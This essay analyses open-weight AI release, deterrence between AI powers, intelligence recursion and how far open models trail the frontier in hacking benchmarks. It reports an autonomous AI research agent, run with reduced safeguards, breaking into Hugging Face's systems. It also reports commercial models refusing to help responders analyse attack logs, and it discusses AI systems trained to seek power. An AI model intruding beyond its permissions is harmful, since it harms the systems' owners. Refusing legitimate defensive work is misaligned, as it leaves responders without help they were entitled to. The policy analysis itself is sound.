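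The same example shows how hard it would be to govern the frontier. Any foreign government can examine a public release to learn roughly what a developer can do, but it has to infer a secret model's abilities from buildings, chips and spies' reports.

Amodei's approach is also hard to reconcile with mutual deterrence. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation. Under MAIM, a lead of that size might frighten a rival into sabotage. A government that follows Amodei's advice has to hope that China can't or won't dare to attack American data centres.

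### When the frontier moves on

Many dangers depend on what a model can do, regardless of how far it is behind the frontier. A model that can help break into a hospital's computers is no safer because a better model exists elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and says that a Chinese equivalent is likely within months. If its developer publishes the weights, everyone will have a capability that was previously limited to a few trusted partners.

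Threats against frontier projects would not keep every dangerous ability out of open-weight models. Suppose states agree on a red line, such as intelligence recursion, and their threats deter every project from crossing it. Frontier projects could still develop dangerous abilities below the line, and those abilities would become public once open-weight models caught up. Skill at hacking has already appeared below that line, and expert help with biological weapons may well do so too. States could draw the line lower, but then far more projects would cross it, and few governments would risk a war over each one.

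How much this matters depends on what people can do during the lag. Six months may be long enough to fix many software vulnerabilities. Amodei expects biology to be much worse, because a capable model might help somebody weaponise a virus quickly, but defending against it would take at least several years. If he is right, Alexander's six months would be far too short.

One good reply is that open models improve partly because the frontier does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways laboratories with few chips keep up: developing better algorithms and data than their richer competitors, copying innovations from them, and training on the outputs of their models. The last two stop working when there is nothing new to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these two methods.

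A threat that slowed the leading projects should therefore also slow the rise of the capability floor. The size of the effect is uncertain, because estimating it means starting from how capabilities have grown with computing in the past and subtracting what distillation seems to recover, for which there is little evidence. Slowing the leaders would help only with abilities that nobody has developed yet, since Chinese laboratories can still catch up with everything American ones have already released.

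### When less computing is enough

The case for governing only the frontier also assumes that dangerous work will continue to need large facilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this in *Against racing to AGI*, so they expect any deterrence regime to be temporary. They don't see how sabotage would stop improvements in algorithms and chips, which don't depend on a big cluster in a particular place. Developers are also getting better at spreading training across many machines. They argue that somebody will eventually be able to go beyond the present frontier without a big data centre.

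A rough calculation shows how long that might take. If the computing needed for a given result halves every *d* months, then cutting it by a factor of *k* takes

T = *d* × log₂ *k* months.

A group with 1,000 H100s would need 28 years to repeat Grok 4's training today. For the group to do it in one year, the compute required would have to fall by a factor of 28. At the average rate Kembery cites, a halving every 8.4 months, this would take about 40 months. His plausible range for the halving time, 5 to 13 months, gives two to just over five years. This estimate excludes better chips, which would shorten the time, and depends on the past trend continuing and applying to this kind of model.

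By then, the group would have only an old model. Large laboratories benefit from the same efficiency improvements and keep adding chips. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As long as more compute produces better models, whoever has the biggest data centres should stay ahead, so falling compute requirements need not help a small project win a race for dominance.

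But that reassurance depends on the large projects continuing to advance, and deterrence is supposed to stop them at the red line. While they are stopped, small projects can keep improving until they reach it too, in places nobody is watching. So the longer a deterrence regime lasts, the less it can rely on watching large sites.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum may understate how much these gains depend on large facilities. Transformer reports that the big AI companies use a lot of computing power for experiments to find better training methods. An attack that stopped those experiments would probably slow progress in efficiency too. Nobody knows by how much, since small laboratories and universities also find better methods.

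The number of large projects is also growing. The first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. If current trends hold, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A state with a red line at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to watch all of them, unless it raised the line each year and allowed increasingly capable models. Epoch AI also expects that developers might spread their largest runs across more clusters, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and this would give an attacker several sites to hit instead of one.

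### What temporary restraint buys

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that temporary deterrence could have value. A pause at the frontier would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced systems, and governments and the public more time to adapt. They think deterrence is most worth considering when there is strong evidence that a catastrophe is imminent or that an adversary is about to gain a decisive advantage. This standard is reasonable, because a two-year delay is worth far more when the alternative is a disaster within months.

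The delay also carries risks. Threats could escalate into war, although an unrestrained race could too, and the paper leaves open which is more dangerous. States that deter one another may also train their AI systems to prevail over a powerful adversary, which could encourage the systems to seek power for themselves. If rivals spend the delay preparing to race again, they will be no safer when it ends.

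Even while it lasted, a regime that governed only the frontier would leave nonproliferation measures to deal with criminals, terrorists and runaway agents, as MAIM's proposers intend. It also would not stop a government from running thousands of copies of a public model to hack its neighbours, because that would not breach a limit on building superintelligence.

Deterrence might also miss a recursion that begins with a public model. If somebody publishes a model good enough to do AI research by itself, any operator of a large data centre can download it and use copies to develop a successor. The chips remain visible, but from outside they look much like chips serving customers. A given stock of chips can also do more of this work over time. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A state that wanted to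 deter recursion would have to watch commercial data centres in many countries, including ones whose owners have never trained a frontier model.

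## The view that withholding weights gains little and openness steadies the balance

Defenders of open release doubt that withholding weights achieves much. They expect capable adversaries to obtain an equivalent model some other way, so a developer that keeps its weights private mainly deprives people who would have used them for protection. Many also think it is dangerous for a few companies to control the best AI. If they are right, publishing weights might make sabotage less likely, since a state has little reason to attack a rival whose models are barely better than those anyone can download.

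### The industry's letter

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and Hugging Face, initially signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. Anthropic is not among them, and Amodei's ranking of the dangers was his reply to the letter.

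The signatories argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They add that closed models are not automatically safe, because intruders can steal or misuse them and the models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. Relying on a few closed models also gives an economy single points of failure.

The letter acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The pessimistic view starts from the same premise, so the dispute is about whether the benefits of release justify the risks. The letter's argument depends on how much open models help defenders compared with attackers, but it offers no estimate of this.

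Many signatories would profit from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Together AI and Fireworks charge for hosting them, and dozens of the smaller companies build products on models they did not train. The letter also asks the government to give start-ups more access to compute and not to restrict distillation as such. But OpenAI and Google earn money from hosted models, so commercial interest doesn't explain every signature equally well.

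A developer's preference for closed or open weights is not a good guide to what is best for the public, because either choice can serve its commercial interests. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, observes that a company with a hosted model collects subscriptions and user data whether or not withholding the weights makes anyone safer. A company that publishes its weights can undercut a competitor's product while misuse harms other people.

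### Other routes to the same capability

*Model Panic*, an essay from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, asks whether limiting access to one provider's model controls the capability or only determines who can get it easily. Its main example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first gave to a small group of organisations so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Within weeks, according to the essay, two security firms got comparable results on the same code by running several older open-weight models together.

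Well-resourced adversaries can also steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or distil a hosted model. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) recounts the White House's allegation that Moonshot built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout concludes that governments should leave open weights alone and push companies to police access to their hosted models.

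These cases show that keeping the weights private is not enough to keep a capability private. Secrecy can still help, because distillation requires the model's outputs, and Moonshot could collect them only because Anthropic was selling access. If a laboratory used its best model only for internal research, the model would be much harder to copy without a spy or a break-in.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues more broadly that export controls can delay a rival but cannot decide who leads in AI. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The essay predicts that if Washington restricted American open releases, universities, start-ups and foreign governments that cannot afford frontier models would build on Chinese models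 instead. This is mostly an argument about national influence, and the essay acknowledges that downloads are a weak measure of use.

This view still matters for deterrence, because a country that stops its own developers from publishing weights does not lower the level of capability available to everyone if foreign developers keep raising it. R Street notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM 5.2 on 13 June, the day after the US government's order against Fable and Mythos, and that hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to strip the new model's safety controls. The release makes American restrictions look futile, but it also supports the pessimists' warning about misuse.

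The argument from substitutes is strongest when one developer decides alone. Moonshot's models can substitute for OpenAI's, and DeepSeek's for Moonshot's, so each company can truthfully claim that withholding its own weights would change little, even though a great deal would change if they all did so. No agreement to do that exists, and an American law could not create one, but the argument is no reason for a government to stop seeking one.

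### What defenders need

The best evidence that defenders need open models comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the company's production systems. OpenAI later identified the main driver as one of its own internal research models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with frontier models from commercial providers. Commey reports that the models refused because their safeguards treated the real attack commands in the logs as offensive material. The response team finished the analysis with a copy of GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so it also did not have to send sensitive evidence to another company.

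Commey is careful not to infer too much from one incident. Nobody ran a matched comparison, Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused, and it is unclear how much GLM 5.2 contributed. He also suggests two remedies that don't require publishing weights. A provider could offer identified emergency responders a mode with fewer restrictions, or supply a vetted model for an operator to keep on its own premises. Either would probably have solved Hugging Face's problem in July.

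Those remedies suit large organisations better than small ones. Stout argues that distributed threats need distributed protection, and that a $200-a-month subscription cannot secure billions of devices. Local open models might be cheap enough to check for phishing or review logs at that scale. He says DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made the systems from its AI Cyber Challenge open source partly for this reason.

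The most capable open models are expensive to run, though. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3, which a foreign intelligence service could afford but a small hospital could not. Smaller models are easier to run. The smaller of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

Finding a flaw also does not protect anyone until somebody writes a fix, tests it and installs it on the affected machines. An attacker has to select a target, get in and avoid detection, but needs only one weak point. Open models help both defenders and attackers, and how much they help each probably varies by field.

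### A model of who gains from release

Commey's paper turns these arguments into a mathematical model. In it, a laboratory has already built an AI system that people could use for attack or defence, and must decide what to do with its weights. The potential users fall into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can pursue substitutes. Defenders can too, though often more slowly. Opportunists would misuse a system that was easy to get, but would make little effort to find one.

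Suppose that the laboratory withholds the weights. Each group then has a constant chance per unit of time of acquiring an adequate substitute, at a rate of λS for sophisticated adversaries and λD for defenders. The rate adds up every available route, so theft and distillation both raise it. The average wait is 1/λ, and the probability that a member of the group has found a substitute by time *t* is

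1 − e^(−λt).

If the laboratory publishes instead, that probability becomes 1 immediately. Release therefore helps only those who would still have been waiting, who make up a share e^(−λt) of the group. If the model adds *q* to the capability of anyone who has it, the expected gain from release at time *t* is

q × e^(−λt).

Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The other figures in the table follow from his formulas.

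| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Has a substitute after one year | Gain from release at one year | Gain from release at two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39q | 0.15q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50q | 0.25q |
| Opportunists | About 0 | Very long | About 0% | Nearly q | Nearly q |

With these rates, release adds more to the defenders than to the sophisticated adversaries, which is the precise version of the claim that withholding hurts the wrong people. The result depends on adversaries finding substitutes faster than defenders do. In a case Commey gives where they are slower, with λS at 0.2 and λD at 1.5, release adds 0.82q to the adversary after a year and only 0.22q to the defender. The result can also change if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

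Commey does not conclude that release is better even when defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries. The largest gain in the table goes to the opportunists. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of capability does the same harm with either kind of attacker. After a year, attackers together gain about 1.39q and defenders 0.50q, so a unit of capability would have to do about 2.8 times as much good with a defender as it does harm with an attacker for the benefit to equal the harm. This calculation leaves out the harm from being unable to recall the weights, which Commey treats separately, and the benefits of release besides defence, such as privacy and competition, which he counts in its favour.

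He compares four policies: hosted access only, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. At his baseline values, early access for defenders scores best, narrowly ahead of publication with safeguards. Hosted access comes third, and publication with few restrictions is a distant last. Safeguards are worth having in this model even though experts can remove them, because they deter some opportunists.

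Early access works only if defenders use it in time. If they deploy protections at a rate of μ a year and an adversary finds a substitute at a rate of λS, the chance that a selected defender finishes first cannot exceed μ/(μ + λS), however long the laboratory waits. At the baseline, where μ is 2.5, this limit is 72 per cent. With slower defenders (μ = 0.5) and faster adversaries (λS = 4), it is 11 per cent, and extending the period of exclusive access would achieve almost nothing.

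Commey also ran 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them and hosted access in 18.3 per cent, but these percentages are not probabilities. When he widened the range of assumptions, hosted access was best in 32.3 per cent of combinations, almost as often as publication with safeguards. Commey acknowledges that nobody has measured the two acquisition rates.

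The adversaries' head start may also be much shorter than the rates imply, because the model assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. If the most likely substitute is another company's open-weight model, both groups get it on the same day, and the head start comes only from theft, distillation and similar routes.

In the paper's most relevant case for rivalry between states, the adversary already has an equivalent model. Withholding the weights then does nothing to weaken that state and may deprive domestic defenders of a useful tool. Commey concludes that restriction still makes sense if it prevents enough misuse by others, but a government that withholds weights for deterrence has to show that its rival lacks the capability, which gets harder as foreign models improve.

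### The danger of a few firms in control

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, bases much of his case on the distribution of power. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* he proposes a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he considers control by a single entity the greatest risk from AI. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Meta would benefit if fewer companies depended on its competitors' closed models.

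The argument also comes from outside companies. Fight for the Future (2026), a group that has campaigned against Meta's data-gathering business, dismissed most of Zuckerberg's essay but agreed that open models are a vital defence against rule by a few oligarchs.

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute is unconvinced by this view in *Balance of terror*, published in Open Forum. He recalls how hard it was to find a stable nuclear strategy for two superpowers, and doubts that a stable strategy would emerge among 8.3 billion people with powerful AI. Even if one did, serious damage might occur first. He notes that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his own principle. He also denies that the only choice is between open access and concentrated power, since elected governments can regulate the companies that hold the best models.

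Regulation is a good answer for citizens of the country that regulates, but it is less reassuring to people abroad. R Street argues that the suspension of Fable in June revealed a kill switch that will put foreigners off American AI. A government that runs its ministries on a hosted American model has to trust both the company and the White House. It can avoid this by using a downloaded model, as long as that model is good enough.

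Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, analysed the wider question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise advanced AI, but calls it "quite problematic" to expect many AI systems to keep one another in check. Systems built from the same template might share a flaw, and openness makes a common template more likely. This applies strongly to open weights, because thousands of derivatives can start from a single model.

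### A smaller prize for racing ahead

These arguments suggest a way openness could support peace between AI powers. No strategist appears to have argued in print that open weights reduce the motive for sabotage, so the argument below combines claims that various authors make separately.

This view begins with the fear behind MAIM, that a rival will gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly" on power. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), states would therefore want assurances that no AI project will upset the balance of power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) name deliberately preserving a balance of AI capabilities as one way to avoid preventive war, though they don't propose using open weights to do it.

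Publishing weights could help preserve that balance by bringing everyone closer to the leader. Patell and Guest point out that a state may feel less threatened if it believes it will eventually catch up, and regular open releases make that belief more plausible. Openness may also have a commercial effect. Stout reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks open weights discourage investment in frontier models. Stout disagrees, because companies have continued to profit from software despite free alternatives. If Ball is right, openness would reduce both the rewards of racing and the money available for it.

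A simple inequality shows what the argument requires. Let P be the chance that the leading state gains a monopoly, L the loss to its rival if that happens, s the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and C the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. The rival has a reason to attack when

s × P × L > C.

With invented values of 0.5 for s, 1,000 for L and 50 for C, the rival attacks if P is above 10 per cent. Open releases that cut P from 30 per cent to 5 per cent would remove the motive, but a cut to 15 per cent would not. If the rival fears for its survival and puts L at 10,000, even a 2 per cent chance of a monopoly is enough to motivate an attack. Public weights may also discourage an attack by lowering s, because a developer can use them to recover from sabotage faster.

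The argument works best if AI progress is gradual. A rival that can download a model only a few months behind the best has little to gain from a war. Delaney's reasoning about a narrow gap between China and the United States implies the same.

### Why a shared floor leaves the largest prize

The argument is much weaker if someone achieves an intelligence recursion. The fear is that a laboratory will have a monopoly on a model it has not released, and publishing last year's model does little to reduce that fear. A recursion could turn even a short lead over the public into a long one. Palladium's *American AI may not survive Chinese* raises the possibility that the first country to reach this stage would have a permanent advantage, and that its models could disrupt other states' efforts to train their own.

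A shared starting point could even favour the strongest competitor. Bostrom expects that if everyone has the same algorithms, differences in computing power and data will largely determine who leads. In an early e-mail that Willison (2024) quotes, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever worried that if AI improved very suddenly, publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous actor with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe system. American laboratories have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so Beijing might not find a common set of models reassuring.

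Bostrom also considers the case where the last step is a new idea rather than more hardware. Suppose an AI breakthrough takes ten ideas, and a large laboratory is twice as likely as a small one to find each. If both work in secret, the large one is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to find all ten. If nine are public, it is only twice as likely to find the last. Openness therefore gives small groups a better chance of winning. That may reduce the fear of any particular rival, but it leaves a state with more projects to watch and less idea of which one to threaten.

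Bostrom was writing about openness in general, including published research and source code. An open-weight release usually reveals less, so it should do less to narrow the gap between competitors.

Another drawback of a close race, Bostrom notes, is that a developer could lose its lead if it took an extra six months to make its system safe. A close race would also make it harder to negotiate the pause that MAIM's supporters hope for, because there would be more parties to persuade and each would have more to fear from a cheat.

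Openness would remove the advantage of a recursion only if the leading laboratory kept publishing its newest models while the recursion was under way. The laboratory would have very strong reasons to stop, and releasing a poorly understood system could be disastrous. Rivals also could not rely on a promise to keep publishing. Meta had built its reputation in AI on open models, yet Axios describes its August releases as a resumption, which implies that it had paused them.

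Some proposals address rivals' fear of the leading AI power without publishing weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a joint project between the United States and its allies would worry adversaries less than a purely American one, because a leader planning a surprise attack would have to persuade the partners in secret. Patell and Guest discuss placing American AI chips in another country, where American companies could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitments. They consider such schemes speculative and politically unlikely. But these schemes would at least constrain a state that had already taken the lead, which a public copy of an older model cannot do.

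## How far open models trail the frontier, and how much warning that leaves

All three views depend on how far the best open-weight model trails the frontier. Estimates from October 2025 to October 2026 range from three to eight months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers measured the gap.

### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI's four-month figure comes from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average time between the two dates was four months. This method is generous to open models, because the researchers resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as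 having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If its central score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months since the start of 2023.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking separately from other skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It ran two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others needing ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had released in June, did about as well as closed models four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older.

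The second test used simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when new. AISI's headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

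In the United States, CAISI, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school examinations. It treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions, then estimates the ability θ of each model and the difficulty δ of each task together. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI scores models on a scale where each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any task. DeepSeek's model performed at the level of GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 as similar to GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it six months behind, and similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, which puts it four months behind.

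The newest estimates are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research. In October 2026 it put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. A September test of visual reasoning, which used photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, showed a gap of about seven months.

| Date | Estimate by | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability since 2023 | 3 months |
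| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability in 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

### Why the figures differ

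The estimated lag can depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models that were two months old. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance, estimated the lag at eight months. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on a high-school mathematics competition. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro scored 44 per cent.

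CAISI's formula shows how an easy test can hide a large gap between models. If GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times V4 Pro's, GPT-5.5 should score 99.6 per cent on tasks where V4 Pro scores 95 per cent, so the two look almost equal. The gap is clear on harder tasks, where V4 Pro scores 5 per cent and GPT-5.5 should score about 43 per cent.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch AI concedes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its estimate of the gap may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them badly. CAISI avoided this by running the models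 on servers it controlled. AISI thinks it slightly underrated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

A single figure for the gap also averages over skills on which it varies widely. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one mathematics test, against 99.5 for Claude Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview 57. A government worried about cyberattacks should use the cyber figures rather than the average.

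All these estimates give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, which is a poor guide to how long open models will take to match today's best. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, and nobody can know the lag at that score until an open model reaches it.

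The researchers' choice of starting date also shortens the figures. They count from a model's public launch or announcement because they seldom know when its developer began using it. Any earlier private use adds to the true lag but not to the warning time. The end date can also mislead, because a model may be offered as a hosted service before its weights are published. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 this way 11 days before the date it had set for publishing the weights, and for GLM-5.3 the interval was about two weeks.

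Six months is probably the best single estimate of how far open models trail the frontier in late 2026. Epoch AI's stricter test and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 both give this figure, and Epoch AI's latest estimate for hacking is close to it. The tests most favorable to open models give four months, and a harsh test of one model gives eight.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested its hacking ability. In their tests, it was clearly the strongest open model so far but clearly weaker than the leading American models.

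| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the model took full control of the program | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

*The 76 per cent is an average reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.*

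The security company Irregular found similar results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from mistakes much better than GLM-5.2, but solved none of the problems in the hardest set.

K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it six or seven times. The difference may matter little to an attacker who can retry. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, 22 of them give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. However, ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a real network has people and software watching for failed attempts, which the simulation did not. AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if somebody gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting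 attacks.

Cheaper models make it easier to retry. In AISI's earlier tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Claude, the closed model, someone could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model, though those attempts would be much weaker.

### When open models caught up with Claude Mythos Preview

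Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off the market because of its hacking skills, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a few dozen organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI*. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported.

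Mythos Preview was a real jump, at least at building exploits (working attacks that use a software flaw). According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. If open models had kept following that trend six months behind, they would have matched it about 13 months after the announcement, in May 2027.

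OpenAI released GPT-5.5, also a closed model, on 23 April, 16 days after Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles (71 per cent against 66) but trailed it on ExploitBench (41 against 57).

Open models first caught up at finding flaws. In June, about ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that the security firm Semgrep and the Wall Street Journal had placed GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos at targeted bug-finding. But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and on ExploitBench GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 closed only part of that gap in July. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) went too far in arguing that restricting Mythos no longer made much difference.

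GLM-5.3 came closer. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company used the time for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners and then published the weights.

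Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and anyone who studies the fix can work out the flaw. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 such fixes to the Firefox browser. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had also built exploits from fixes, producing one-click exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The studies are not directly comparable, because Anthropic tested attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine in isolation.

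GLM-5.3's weights became public less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, giving anyone with enough hardware one of Mythos Preview's dangerous capabilities. In hacking overall, however, Epoch AI's October estimate puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier. Counting back from its August release, that places it level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months may prove right for the whole set of skills, but open models matched some individual skills sooner.

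### How distillation shortens the lag

A developer can distil a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers to many questions and tasks, without needing its weights. For long jobs such as programming, the developer can also record every step the stronger model took and train on those. The stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error needed to find good solutions, so the copier can get them for the price of a subscription.

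Selling access to a frontier model helps others catch up because they can copy its answers. They have far fewer answers to copy when access is limited to a few dozen vetted partners.

Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts, which averaged about 670 exchanges each. A busy programmer could easily send that many requests, so a limit on each account would also catch honest customers. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The roughly seven months that ChinaTalk attributes to copying include ordinary borrowing of other people's ideas, so they are an upper limit on the contribution of distillation alone.

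If Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, as the White House claims, it had little time to do so. Because of the government's order in June, Fable was available for only about 18 of the 37 days between its launch and K3's. Moonshot could have collected many answers in that time, but they probably shaped no more than the last stage of K3's training. Earlier Claude models would have been available for much longer.

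The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weak at hacking. This is plausible because Fable has safeguards against writing exploits, so a model trained on its answers would see few good examples of them. But K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot had spent little effort on security.

Z.ai's progress suggests another explanation for short lags. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the simplest explanation is that the company is very good at its work, having developed this line of models for longer than almost anyone. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports the company's claim that the model's hacking skills emerged as it expanded reinforcement learning across longer and more varied programming jobs. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and its developer reinforces what works. If Z.ai is right, cutting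 off access to American models would slow Chinese developers less than ChinaTalk's figures suggest. But Z.ai has an obvious interest in crediting its own training, and a developer can use both reinforcement learning and American models to build the same model.

### How much of the lag is usable

Not all of the lag is available for preparation. Somebody has to notice the new capability, decide what to do and then put defences in place. If L is the lag, the usable warning is

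U = L − (time to detect + time to decide + time to deploy).

A negative result means that the capability becomes public before the defences are ready. The following cases are illustrative, with invented figures in months.

| Case | Lag | Detect | Decide | Deploy | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer announces the capability at once | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| The developer keeps it quiet for two months | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
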